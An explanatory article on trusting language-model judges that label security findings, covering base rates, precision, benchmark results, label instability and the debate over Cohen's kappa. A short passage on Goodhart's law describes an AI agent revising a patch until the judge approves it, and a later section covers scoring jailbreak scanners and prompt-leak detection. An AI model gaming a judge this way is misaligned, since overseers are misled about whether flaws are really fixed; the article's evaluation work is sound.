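# Trusting a language model's labels in security analysis without ground truth

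## Labels, verifiers and the missing ground truth

In software security, a label is a verdict on a piece of code or a file, such as "this warning points to a real bug", "this function contains a vulnerability" or "this patch removes the flaw". Labels determine which warnings a developer reads, which reports reach a program's maintainers, and which results a research paper reports. They used to come from human reviewers, older software tools and records of past repairs. Security teams and researchers now also ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to supply labels or confirm those from an earlier tool.

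A candidate finding is an item that a security tool has proposed but nobody has yet confirmed. The judge is the language model that accepts or rejects it. Ground truth is the truth about the finding, whether or not anyone has established it. Nobody can look up ground truth, so evaluators score a judge by comparing its labels with reference labels, which they have decided to treat as correct. In security, reference labels are often wrong.

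### An alert, a vulnerability, a patch

A static analyser reads source code without running it and raises an alert wherever some path through the program seems to lead to an error, such as a division by zero. To avoid missing errors, it also considers paths that no real execution could follow, so many of its alerts are false alarms. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 alerts from the advertising software of Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Developers judged each alert, and a second group of reviewers then checked the code again, knowing the first verdict. They classified 105 alerts as real and 328 as false.

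The labels are expert opinion, given twice, and took 10 to 20 minutes per alert. At that pace, a thousand alerts would take roughly 170 to 330 hours, which helps explain why companies want a model to judge them instead. The model-based methods that Du and colleagues tried took 2 to 110 seconds and cost at most 12 cents per alert. The best of them, which combined a model with static analysis, removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the real bugs.

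A suspected vulnerability is a bigger claim than an alert because it holds only if an attacker could use the error. The most direct way to test the claim is to write and run an exploit, an input that makes the program misbehave in the suspected way. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) ranks the possible evidence by strength. A label alone is only a claim that a flaw exists, a patch narrows down where it lies, and a working exploit shows that an input can reach it, at least in the tested environment. Working exploits are hard to obtain. For one benchmark, 448 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, yielded 23 working exploits. No exploit is publicly available for 78.9% of CVE entries.

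Even a working exploit may not prove that a vulnerability exists. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk on vulnerability hunting at the security company XBOW, Dolan-Gavitt mentions web applications for home storage devices, many of which deliberately let users read any file. An exploit that reads a file there works but reveals no flaw. Only the maintainers can say what they intended, and they are hard to reach. XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities in one project, of which 22 had received CVE numbers by the time of the talk. About 650 more issues were in a backlog because finding maintainers and sending them reports had been the hardest part to automate.

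Expert review is the usual substitute for ground truth. Four professional researchers spent 600 hours labelling Devign, a widely used collection of vulnerable and harmless code functions, in two rounds with cross-checks. A later audit by Risse and colleagues found an actual vulnerability in 47 of 100 functions that Devign marks as vulnerable. In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared the verdicts of Risse's team on another collection, BigVul, with those of a different group of experts. The two groups agreed on 77% of the 70 functions both had examined. That figure includes agreement expected by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa subtracts.

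The natural way to check a label that says a patch fixes a flaw is to run the exploit against the program before and after the change. But 70.2% of the patches for CVE entries contain no test files, according to a study that Nong and colleagues cite. Ordinary tests don't show that a patch is secure either. Of the patches by AI coding agents that did their intended job, 4.3% to 6.0% were still vulnerable, even with no attacker interfering.

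Dataset builders also derive labels from patches, which causes much of the error in public datasets. They commonly take a commit (a recorded change to the code) that fixed a vulnerability and label every function it changed as vulnerable. Zhang and Chen examine one such commit in the compression library zstd. BigVul labels all four functions it changed as vulnerable, although three of the changes only add debugging messages. Their AI agent rebuilt the old version and found an input that made one function write one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer. The fixed version returned an error on the same input.

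They applied this procedure to all 35,849 functions that three popular datasets mark as vulnerable. Execution confirmed 57.2% of the labels and led to a correction for 19.0%. Another 22.3% stayed undecided after an attack, and the agent never obtained a usable measurement for the remaining 1.5%, so almost a quarter of the labels are still open. Two of the authors then reviewed 581 of the decisions without seeing the agent's verdicts, and supported at least 90% of them in every group. Language models made it possible to check far more functions than earlier audits, which had often stopped at 50 to 100 per dataset.

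### The claim that code is safe

One successful run shows that a flaw exists, but no number of failed runs can rule one out, since the next input may trigger it. Zhang and Chen therefore do not call a function harmless just because their agent failed to break it. Before overturning a label, they require seven checks, including evidence that the disputed line ran and that the measuring tool could have detected the suspected defect. They also require an explanation, based on the source code, of why the original label was wrong. Even then, the verdict covers only the mechanism they tested.

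In most datasets, the label "not vulnerable" has far less evidence behind it. Of the 25,807 distinct functions that the three datasets mark as vulnerable, 2,707 also appear with the label "not vulnerable".

Mathematical proof can do better, and AI has made it much cheaper. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents verified xv6, a small teaching operating system, in 102 days for less than $3,000 in subscriptions plus some rented computing. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) estimates that the cost of this kind of assurance has fallen by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. But a proof covers only the properties someone wrote down, and the same paper describes a faulty key-derivation routine that passed every proof obligation. "Safe" here means that the code meets its specification, which is a much better-supported claim than an opinion but a narrower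 one than "safe" in the everyday sense.

Ruling out a single alert is a more modest task. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), a language model reconstructs the context around a warning, and a conventional program analysis then determines whether the error can occur in that context. On 200 warnings from Android kernel drivers, 40 of them confirmed bugs, this method discarded 78 to 102 of the 160 false alarms, depending on the model, and none of the bugs. That still left 58 to 82 false alarms. Methods that left the final decision to the model missed confirmed bugs with every model tested.

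### From candidate finding to published number

A typical pipeline begins with a tool that proposes candidate findings. It may be a static analyser, a program that feeds software many unusual inputs, or another language model. The judge reads each candidate, often with the surrounding code and the tool's own explanation, and accepts or rejects it. People sometimes label a subset of the candidates, called the audit sample, to see how often the judge is right. The accepted findings become a count in a paper, a dataset that trains or tests other tools, or a bug report sent to a maintainer.

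This process misses a real flaw if the tool never proposes it or the judge rejects it. If people audit only a sample of the accepted findings, they can find false alarms but not missed flaws.

All three outputs exist in practice. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) describes CleanVul, a dataset that uses a language model to score code changes from 0 to 4 by how likely they are to fix a vulnerability. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) points to industrial pipelines in which a model removes most false alerts and keeps most real ones. It also points to general-purpose coding agents that filter alerts well but risk suppressing real vulnerabilities.

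*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Eight relied throughout on unvalidated labels made by a model, six did so in part, and one probably did. Nine of those 15 papers discussed the problem, a far higher share than for most of the other pitfalls in the review.

### What an accepted finding is worth

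Suppose a tool proposes 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are real. The base rate, the share of candidates that are real, is then 5%. This rate is realistic. Du and colleagues cite studies of projects like the Linux kernel in which well-known analysers such as CodeQL and Infer were wrong in more than 95% of their reports of null-pointer dereferences, a common kind of error.

A judge then reads all 1,000 findings. It accepts 90% of the real ones (its sensitivity) and 10% of the unreal ones (its false-positive rate).

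| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not real | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of accepted findings that are real. Here it is 45 out of 140, or 32%. With *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate, the general formula is

precision = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

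The judge labels 900 of the 1,000 candidates correctly, yet about two-thirds of the findings it accepts are false, because 10% of the 950 false candidates is more than 90% of the 50 real ones. Dolan-Gavitt makes the same point with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

A developer can also use the formula to decide what to improve. A judge that caught all 50 real findings, with the same false-positive rate, would raise precision only to 34%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to about 83%. The base rate matters just as much, so precision on one project is a poor guide to precision on another. At Tencent's base rate of 24%, the original judge would reach a precision of 74% without any improvement, provided its two error rates stayed the same on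 the new alerts, which can't be assumed.

Whether 32% is bad depends on how the 140 findings are used. If developers are going to check them anyway, at 15 minutes each, the judge has cut their work from 250 hours to 35, but nobody will look at five real flaws. That may be a very good tradeoff. If a paper reports the 140 as "140 vulnerabilities", the count is nearly three times too high. Outside a worked example, nobody knows that the true number is 50, so people have to estimate the base rate and both error rates from reference labels, which may contain mistakes too.

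### The antivirus precedent

Security researchers have treated tool output as ground truth before. VirusTotal is an online service that runs a file past about 70 antivirus engines and returns each engine's verdict. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi et al., 2020) surveyed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal. Fifty of them counted a file as malicious if even one engine flagged it, and 104 collected the verdicts only once.

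Zhu and colleagues then had 65 engines rescan 14,423 files every day for more than a year. After day 50, only 9.37% of the files kept the same verdict from every engine until the end of the study. Most changes of verdict were brief, and the combined label was mostly stable when a file counted as malicious once a moderate number of engines flagged it. A stable label can still be wrong, and some engines' verdicts were so closely correlated that their agreement was effectively a single verdict.

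A more careful version of this practice is still in use. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 3.2 million files, labels a file malicious if at least five engines without known business ties flag it, and benign if none does on a rescan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. The wait matters because 6,315 files that no engine had flagged at first later qualified as malicious. Even so, agreement between tools is weak evidence that a label is correct. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two programs that turn antivirus output into malware family names. On 25.38% of the samples that both had named, the programs agreed with each other but contradicted the experts' reports.

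### A wrong label and a label that has become a target

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of artificial agents, describes this as optimisation amplifying slight differences between a stated goal and the real one.

The judge in the example accepted 95 findings that were not real. The tool's output did not depend on the judge, so a new batch from the same tool should contain a similar share of these errors, and an audit sample can estimate it. That changes if the tool's developers rewrite its explanations until the judge accepts more of them, or if an AI agent keeps revising a patch until the judge approves it. The process then selects for whatever the judge accepts, whether or not the flaw is real or the patch works, and the 10% false-positive rate measured beforehand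 no longer describes the resulting findings.

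## How a model reaches a verdict on a finding, and where it goes wrong

The judge in the worked example accepted 90% of the real findings and 10% of the false ones. In practice, both rates depend on the model, the code it sees, the wording of its instructions and whether it can look anything up.

A verification call starts with a prompt that contains the candidate finding, some of the code and an instruction to decide whether the finding is real. The model then reasons about the code in writing. If it is an agent, meaning it can use tools, it can also open more files or run commands. The call ends with a label, and an error can enter at every step.

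### Inside a verification call

The first source of error is missing context. One small Java program in the OWASP Benchmark, a public test collection for security tools, builds a file path from a value that looks like user input. If a user controlled that value, an attacker could read files outside the intended folder. But the value comes from a helper class in another file, and that class always returns the same harmless word. When *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gave a model only the first file, the model wrongly confirmed the alert. An agent that could open the second file correctly dismissed it.

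A different kind of error arises when the model isn't told what counts as "vulnerable". An instruction to decide whether code contains a security vulnerability leaves open whether a protection elsewhere in the system counts, or whether a missing precaution is itself a flaw. Xiong and Zhang examined 85 failed runs on alerts about weak encryption. In all of them, the agent had confirmed the alert because internal error details were displayed to users, which may be a real weakness but isn't the one the alert described. Giving an agent more freedom can make this worse. One agent design using DeepSeek Chat turned 145 correct dismissals into false alarms, often because it had started looking for other problems instead of checking the alert.

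The prompt may also contain the earlier tool's explanation, which can be persuasive but false. *Trusting the Tool* tested this by attaching notes to vulnerable functions and their fixed versions. Some notes on vulnerable functions falsely claimed that a safety check was present and cited a line number. The model deepseek-chat detected 64% of vulnerable functions with these notes, compared with 75% with true notes about the same operations. The largest significant drop in any model was 19 percentage points.

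False alarms did much less harm. When a note claimed that a fixed function lacked a check, deepseek-chat was right more often than with true notes (79% against 67%), because it looked for the check and found it. This is encouraging for models that judge alerts, since an alert is a claim of danger. The bigger risk is a tool reporting that some part of the code is safe. Instructions to distrust the notes did not reliably help. Checking each note in a separate call and showing the model which had failed recovered 12 points of accuracy for deepseek-chat. A second model gained half as much, which could be due to chance.

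Finally, the label can change when the prompt is reworded, or even when the same prompt is run again. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a model to classify 200 skills, which are packages of instructions for AI agents. Repeating the same call changed 11 labels, and rewording the prompt changed 18. Seven skills changed labels in both tests, so much of the instability came from the same borderline cases.

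### Matching a known flaw or judging from the code

Some prompts include a reference answer, such as a description of a known vulnerability, so the judge only has to decide whether the finding describes the same flaw. Burton, Shala and Das, of the security company Trend Micro, show in *LLM as a Judge* that this helps. They asked GPT-4o whether a chatbot had revealed its hidden instructions in a reply. GPT-4o missed the leak until they supplied the original instructions for comparison.

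A simple script can sometimes match findings to known vulnerabilities without a model. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) evaluates BugStone, a scanner built from past vulnerability fixes, on an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL. A script compared the scanner's findings with 64 vulnerabilities that became public later, and counted a match when the file and function were the same. The script agreed with human decisions in 59 of 63 test cases. But a reference list covers only known flaws, so a finding that matches nothing may be a false alarm or a new discovery.

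Without a reference, the judge has to work out what the code does with any input an attacker might choose, and whether that breaks a rule the code was supposed to follow. The answer may depend on a network setting or on the developers' intentions, neither of which is in the code. The flaw may still exist even if the judge finds no input that triggers it, just as it may after failed test runs.

A model can confirm a finding more easily when it can run code. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) conclude in *SoK* that agents which validate flaws and produce proof can now match an expert's precision of about nine correct results in ten. They measured only precision because nobody knows how many flaws a system missed in real software.

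### Judges scored against known answers

To measure missed flaws, researchers need code whose flaws they already know. Xiong and Zhang tested three agent designs (Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent) with three models each. On the OWASP Benchmark, at least one of four static analysers flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 reduced that to 6.3%, while the same model without an agent reduced it to 23.0%. DeepSeek Chat performed best without an agent.

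The most successful combination also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 vulnerable programs it judged, a sensitivity of 78%. About half the programs in this collection are vulnerable, and the precision works out at about 93%. If only 5% were vulnerable, the same error rates would give a precision of 39%.

Its misses varied widely by type of flaw. It dismissed 1% of the SQL injections, in which an attacker's input ends up in a database command, but 77% of the weak encryption flaws and 85% of the weak hashing flaws. A judge can trace an injection through the code step by step, but recognising weak hashing as a flaw requires knowing which algorithms are weak and deciding whether that matters in this program. A single sensitivity figure for all vulnerabilities would hide this difference.

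Xiong and Zhang also took 50 alerts from real Java projects, 31 of them false according to labels that mostly came from one author. They report precision and recall for detecting false alarms, so a high recall there means that the agent removed most of the noise. In terms of real flaws, the results for the OpenHands agent look like this:

| Model | Sensitivity (recall of real flaws) | False-positive rate | Precision |
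|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 32% | 63% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 100% | 61% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 33% | 7% | 75% |

GPT-5 removed 93% of the false alarms, the best result in the comparison, but it also dismissed two-thirds of the real flaws. The sample is small, so these figures are rough.

The best results came from 50 alerts in C and C++ projects, whose vulnerable code and fixes were newer than Claude Sonnet 4's training data. SWE-agent with that model kept 27 of 28 real flaws and removed 21 of 22 false alarms. The model alone removed only 8 false alarms, and giving it all at once the files the agent had opened did not raise that number. The agent's advantage seems to have come from following the code step by step, not just from seeing more of it.

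*SASTBENCH* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) found much weaker performance. To imitate a real queue, the researchers mixed 299 published vulnerabilities with 2,438 findings from the static analyser Semgrep that they presumed to be false alarms. Across 12 combinations of model and agent, precision ranged from 10% to 17% and sensitivity from 24% to 87%. About 11% of the items were real, so accepting everything would have given 11% precision. The best combination by the paper's main measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro with an expert-written prompt, reached 17% precision and 58% sensitivity.

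The benchmark may explain part of the gap. Nobody checked every presumed false alarm individually, and each combination ran only once. The two kinds of item also come from different sources, which a program can partly tell apart without any security reasoning. A small neural network trained on labelled examples reached 33% precision and 39% sensitivity on a test subset. It beat every agent on Feiglin and Dar's main measure, which makes the agents' low scores harder to interpret, though Feiglin and Dar regard the network's result as limited success and as evidence against easy shortcuts.

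The largest of the three tests is the Deception Benchmark, which AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduced in September 2026. AWS sells security services, and one of the 12 models it tested is Amazon's own. The benchmark has 14,822 samples, of which 9,695 count towards the score. About half of these are safe code that looks risky, such as a database query that seems open to injection but handles user input safely. AWS discarded samples that models solved easily, so error rates on ordinary code should be lower.

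Each model judged the code twice, once with a direct prompt and once with a prompt that called for a proof of exploit. Each judgment was made in a single pass without tools. The table shows three of the models, with precision calculated from AWS's published rates.

| Model | Prompt | Sensitivity (recall) | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Direct | 98.5% | 81.0% | 57% |
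| GPT-5.4 | Proof of exploit | 66.4% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Direct | 99.8% | 95.7% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proof of exploit | 83.6% | 32.5% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Direct | 94.8% | 41.5% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proof of exploit | 83.2% | 24.9% | 78% |

With the second prompt, every model raised fewer false alarms but missed more flaws. No model got both error rates below 10% with either prompt. Under the direct prompt, Claude Opus 5's false-positive rate was less than half that of Opus 4.8, but its sensitivity was about five points lower.

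AWS doubts that agents would do much better at recognising safe code, because more passes would only repeat the same judgement. Xiong and Zhang's experiment with identical files is evidence against that, although it rests on only 22 false alarms.

### Vulnerable functions and their fixed versions

A judge that calls almost everything vulnerable can score well on some measures. Paired tests reveal this by giving the judge a vulnerable function and, in a separate call, the same function after the fix, and counting the pair as correct only if both labels are right. In 2024, GPT-4 labeled both versions correctly for 12.9% of the pairs in PrimeVul, the dataset that introduced the test, even when prompted to reason step by step.

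Later models have improved little when they see only the function. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, on six collections of pairs. The models labelled both versions correctly in 6% to 25% of pairs, depending on the model and collection, while flipping a coin for each function would achieve 25%.

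On 1,000 pairs from their own collection, GPT-5.2 called both versions vulnerable in 82% and labelled both correctly in 11%. It still had the highest F1 of the seven models, a common score that combines precision and sensitivity. Its F1 was 0.67, the same as it would get by calling every function vulnerable. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled both versions correctly in 18% of the pairs and reversed the labels in only 2%. Random guessing would reverse about as many pairs as it got right, so the model picked up some of the difference between the versions.

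This is a harsh test because some flaws are visible only in the code that calls the function. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well people do on the same pairs. They cite a multi-agent system that first writes down how the code should behave and that reached 64% on PrimeVul's pairs. *TREAT* (2025) reports 90.8% for GPT-4.1 on the same dataset, an unexplained outlier.

### Another run, another judge

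A model's output can vary by chance even when its randomness is set to zero. *The History Is the Detector* ran GPT-5 mini ten times on the same 8,115 candidate findings from an old version of Pillow, an image-processing library. The model reported a similar number of findings in each run, between 125 and 147. Across all ten runs it reported 243 different findings, and only 56 of those appeared every time.

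The judge gave 93.1% of the candidates the same label in all ten runs. That figure is high mainly because the judge rejected most candidates every time, so it is weak evidence of consistency on the short list of accepted findings that people would read. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) found a similar contrast in tools that look for malicious skills. Their F1 scores were mostly stable over three runs, yet one tool changed its verdict on 64% of the items in one collection. Stronger models can also be inconsistent. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict all ten times for only 7 or 11 of 26 test prompts, depending on the set-up.

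Repeated runs can recover some flaws that a single run misses. The old version of Pillow contained 21 vulnerabilities that became public later, but only five were among the candidates. A typical run reported one of the five, and ten runs together reported four. The other 16 never reached the judge, so more runs could not recover them.

Findings that recur across runs may also be more trustworthy. The security vendor Snyk, in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), had models scan the same code five times. Of the findings that matched those of Snyk's own analyser, 85% appeared in every run, compared with 14% of the others. But a judge can repeat a mistake, and some of the unmatched findings may be real.

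Changing the model that acts as judge can affect the results even more. On the same Pillow candidates, single runs produced 127 findings with GPT-5.5, 36 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nobody tested these findings by running the code, so the experiment can't show which count is closest to the truth.

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Garak, a scanner that sends attack prompts to a language model and reports how many attacks succeed. They kept the attacks and the replies of three models fixed, and changed only the evaluator, the component that decides whether an attack worked. They replaced Garak's default evaluators, which rely mostly on fixed rules such as keyword matching, with the model Grok-4.1. The default evaluators and Grok-4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than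 half of the replies in six categories.

Erez and colleagues then used GPT-5.2 to produce reference labels for the 22 unstable categories. Garak's evaluators agreed with these labels 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 agreed 89% of the time, although the fixed rules did better than Grok-4.1 in four categories. GPT-5.2 agreed with a human on 93% of 200 replies. They estimate that a reported success rate can be off by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, depending on the evaluator. This is the worst case, in which all of an evaluator's errors shift the rate in the same direction.

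### Unequal costs and the "uncertain" label

A wrongly dismissed flaw usually does more harm than a false alarm, because it may stay in the program until an attacker finds it, while a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes this imbalance in security operations centres, where a closed alert may receive no further review.

In the worked example, at 15 minutes per check, the judge saved about 214 hours on false candidates and lost five real flaws. Leaving aside the price of the model, it was worth using if missing a flaw costs less than about 43 hours of a reviewer's time. In general, if a wasted check costs *c* and a missed flaw costs *m*, a person should look at a finding whenever its probability of being real is above

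*c* / (*c* + *m*).

If missing a real flaw is as bad as making 99 wasted checks, a finding is worth checking when it has more than a 1% chance of being real. A judge that rejects every finding it considers "probably false" would be far too strict.

The right prompt also depends on the consequences of each kind of error and on the base rate, the share of candidates that are real flaws. At GPT-5.4's error rates from the AWS test, switching to the stricter prompt for 1,000 candidates, 50 of them real, would avoid about 674 false alarms but miss 16 more flaws. That would save about 42 checks, or ten and a half hours, for each extra missed flaw. If half the candidates were real, it would save only about half an hour for each extra missed flaw, and the stricter prompt would be much harder to justify.

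Feiglin and Dar recommend F2, a score that gives sensitivity more weight than precision, because a missed vulnerability is usually worse than a false alarm. But the values in their F2 column match the formula for F0.5, which gives precision more weight. With the F2 formula, Claude Sonnet 4.5 narrowly overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro for first place.

A third label, "uncertain, send to a person", lets a judge avoid guessing. Its value depends on whether the judge applies it to the findings it would otherwise get wrong. Suppose that in the worked example the judge had marked 60 of its 860 rejections as uncertain, including four of the five missed flaws. People reviewing those 60 would find the four flaws in 15 hours. If the judge had picked the 60 at random, they would probably contain no real flaws.

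Models do not always answer "unknown" when they should. GPT-5 mini could give that answer about the Pillow candidates, but did so for only 4 to 19 per run, while 509 candidates switched between "real" and "false alarm" over the ten runs. Disagreement between runs may therefore be a better reason to involve a person than an "unknown" from the judge. However, it would miss errors that the judge repeats in every run, and checking all 509 candidates would take about 127 hours.

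The extra label also complicates scoring. When Xiong and Zhang stopped their agent from opening other files, it answered "unknown" for 26 of the 50 C and C++ alerts that it had previously labelled correctly. It got 22 right, so its accuracy was 44% if "unknown" counts as an error. Among the alerts it did decide, at least 92% of its labels were correct, and it dismissed no real flaws. Neither percentage is informative without the number of alerts left for people to check.

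## How Cohen's kappa measures agreement

Researchers can measure a judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate only on findings whose true status they know. When they don't know it, they often have two raters, such as a person and a model, label the same findings separately, and count how often the labels match. This count doesn't require ground truth, but it can be badly misleading on its own.

In the worked example, 50 of the 1,000 candidate findings were real, and the judge's labels matched the truth for 900. A judge that rejected all 1,000 without reading any code would match the truth for 950. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The judge that rejects everything gets a kappa of 0 when compared with the truth, and the original judge gets 0.43.

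### The formula

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure agreement, corrected for chance, between two raters who sort items into unordered categories, as Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) recount in *Beyond kappa*. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is the agreement that the raters achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance. It is 1 if they agree on everything, 0 if they agree exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that.

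Chance agreement comes from each rater's totals. If one rater labels a share *p* of the findings "real" and the other a share *q*, then

chance agreement = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*).

The first term is the share of findings that both raters would call real if their choices were unrelated, and the second is the share that both would call not real. "Chance" here means that a rater who calls 6% of findings real would still call 6% real, but would pick them without looking at the code.

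*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) shows that several rival statistics use the same fraction as kappa and differ only in how they define chance agreement. Most arguments about kappa are about that definition.

### Same agreement, different kappa

Suppose two raters label 100 findings and agree on 92 of them. In the first case, each rater calls half of the findings real.

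| First table | B: real | B: not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: real | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| A: not real | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84.

In the second case, each rater calls only six findings real.

| Second table | B: real | B: not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: real | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A: not real | 4 | 90 | 94 |
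| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Chance agreement is now 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29.

The raters disagree on eight findings in both tables. In the second table, two people who each picked six findings at random would agree on about 89 of the 100, almost always because neither had picked the finding. That leaves little room to improve on chance. These raters agreed on 92, which is 29% of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement.

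Kappa can also fall when the raters' accuracy stays the same. Two judges with the error rates from the worked example each accept 90% of real findings and 10% of unreal ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of findings whatever the base rate, but their kappa depends heavily on that rate.

| Base rate | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |
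| 24% | 82% | 59% | 0.56 |
| 5% | 82% | 76% | 0.25 |
| 1% | 82% | 81% | 0.07 |

This is the prevalence effect, where "prevalence" is the statistical term for how common a category is. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) made it famous as one of two "paradoxes" in *High agreement but low Kappa*. According to Artstein and Poesio, Di Eugenio and Glass called it the prevalence problem in 2004.

Di Eugenio and Glass also described a bias problem, in which kappa rises as the raters' totals move apart when observed agreement stays the same. If all eight disagreements in the second table were findings that A accepted and B rejected, kappa would rise only from 0.29 to 0.31. Kappa alone doesn't show which way the errors go, which matters to a security team. If A is the model and B is a careful reviewer, the model would now only raise false alarms, whereas in the original table it also missed flaws.

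Queues of security findings usually look more like the second table because most candidates are false alarms. Many benchmarks look like the first table because their builders made about half the items vulnerable. A kappa measured on such a benchmark is therefore not comparable with one from a real queue, even if the judge performs equally well on both.

### The dispute over which statistic to report

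Many researchers consider a kappa of 0.29 with 92% agreement a defect in kappa, and several alternative measures give a higher number. The last column below shows the average score two raters would get if each picked six of the 100 findings at random.

| Statistic | First table | Second table | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% | 89% |
| Agreement on "real" | 92% | 33% | 6% |
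| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Agreement on "real" leaves out the findings that both raters rejected. In the second table, the raters used the label "real" 12 times in total, and four of those labels, or 33%, matched the other rater's.

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK) in 1993. It fixes chance agreement at 50%. With two categories, it equals twice the observed agreement minus one, so it adds no information to the 92% figure.

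The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 for situations like the one in the second table. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) objects that kappa's chance term treats every label as if it might be a guess. In his model, raters guess only on some items and are certain, and correct, about the rest. When at least one of two raters guesses, they agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often at least one rater guesses, so Gwet has to estimate it.

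Gwet uses the totals to estimate the probability of a guess as 4*m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average share of items that the raters call real. This probability is 1 when the labels are evenly split and close to 0 when nearly all are the same. Chance agreement is half of it, 2*m*(1 − *m*). In the second table, chance agreement is 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91.

Gwet's motivating example has 125 cases. Two raters agree that a trait is present in 118 of them and disagree about the other seven, so their agreement is 94.4%. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet regards this negative score as plainly wrong, but the raters never agreed that the trait was absent. If the rare label were "vulnerable", a security team would have good reason to worry about them.

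*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) criticizes AC1's chance term. When both raters give a label to the same share *m* of the items, 2*m*(1 − *m*) is the probability that two unrelated raters *disagree*, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. In the paper's example, two raters each give the same label to 90% of the items and disagree as often as those totals allow, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76.

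Raters who picked at random, without looking at the code, would also average an AC1 of 0.87 in the table, so most of the 0.91 is not evidence of skill. The worked example is stronger evidence against AC1 and PABAK, because both rank the judge that rejects everything above the judge that finds 45 of the 50 real flaws, while kappa ranks them correctly. Compared with the truth, the judge that rejects everything gets an AC1 of 0.95 and a PABAK of 0.90, and the better judge gets 0.88 and 0.80.

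Supporters of AC1 have a good argument about stability. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than kappa. In the second table, changing one of B's labels on a finding that A called real can move kappa down to 0.13 or up to 0.42, while AC1 stays between 0.90 and 0.92. AC1 is stable partly because it hardly changes with the labels on the few findings that would show the raters' skill.

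A low kappa doesn't prove that the raters are bad. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses a pipeline of models to track harms from AI, reports a kappa of 0.000 on some subsets where one annotator had given every item the same label. The paper attributes this to the prevalence effect and relies on the high AC1 and raw agreement instead. The annotator may have been right about every item, but using only one label doesn't show that they can tell the categories apart, and the kappa of 0 reflects that. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2023) contrasts Gwet's view with that of Kraemer and colleagues, who wrote in 2002 that high reliability is very hard to achieve with any measure when the items are nearly all alike.

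The two sides may agree about how accurate the raters in the second table are. Suppose the raters are equally accurate on real and unreal findings, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then 92% agreement implies that each labels about 96% of findings correctly, and their totals imply that only about two of the 100 findings are real. The raters are accurate, as a high AC1 would suggest, but only about 32% of the findings they call real would be real, which is the base-rate problem from the worked example again.

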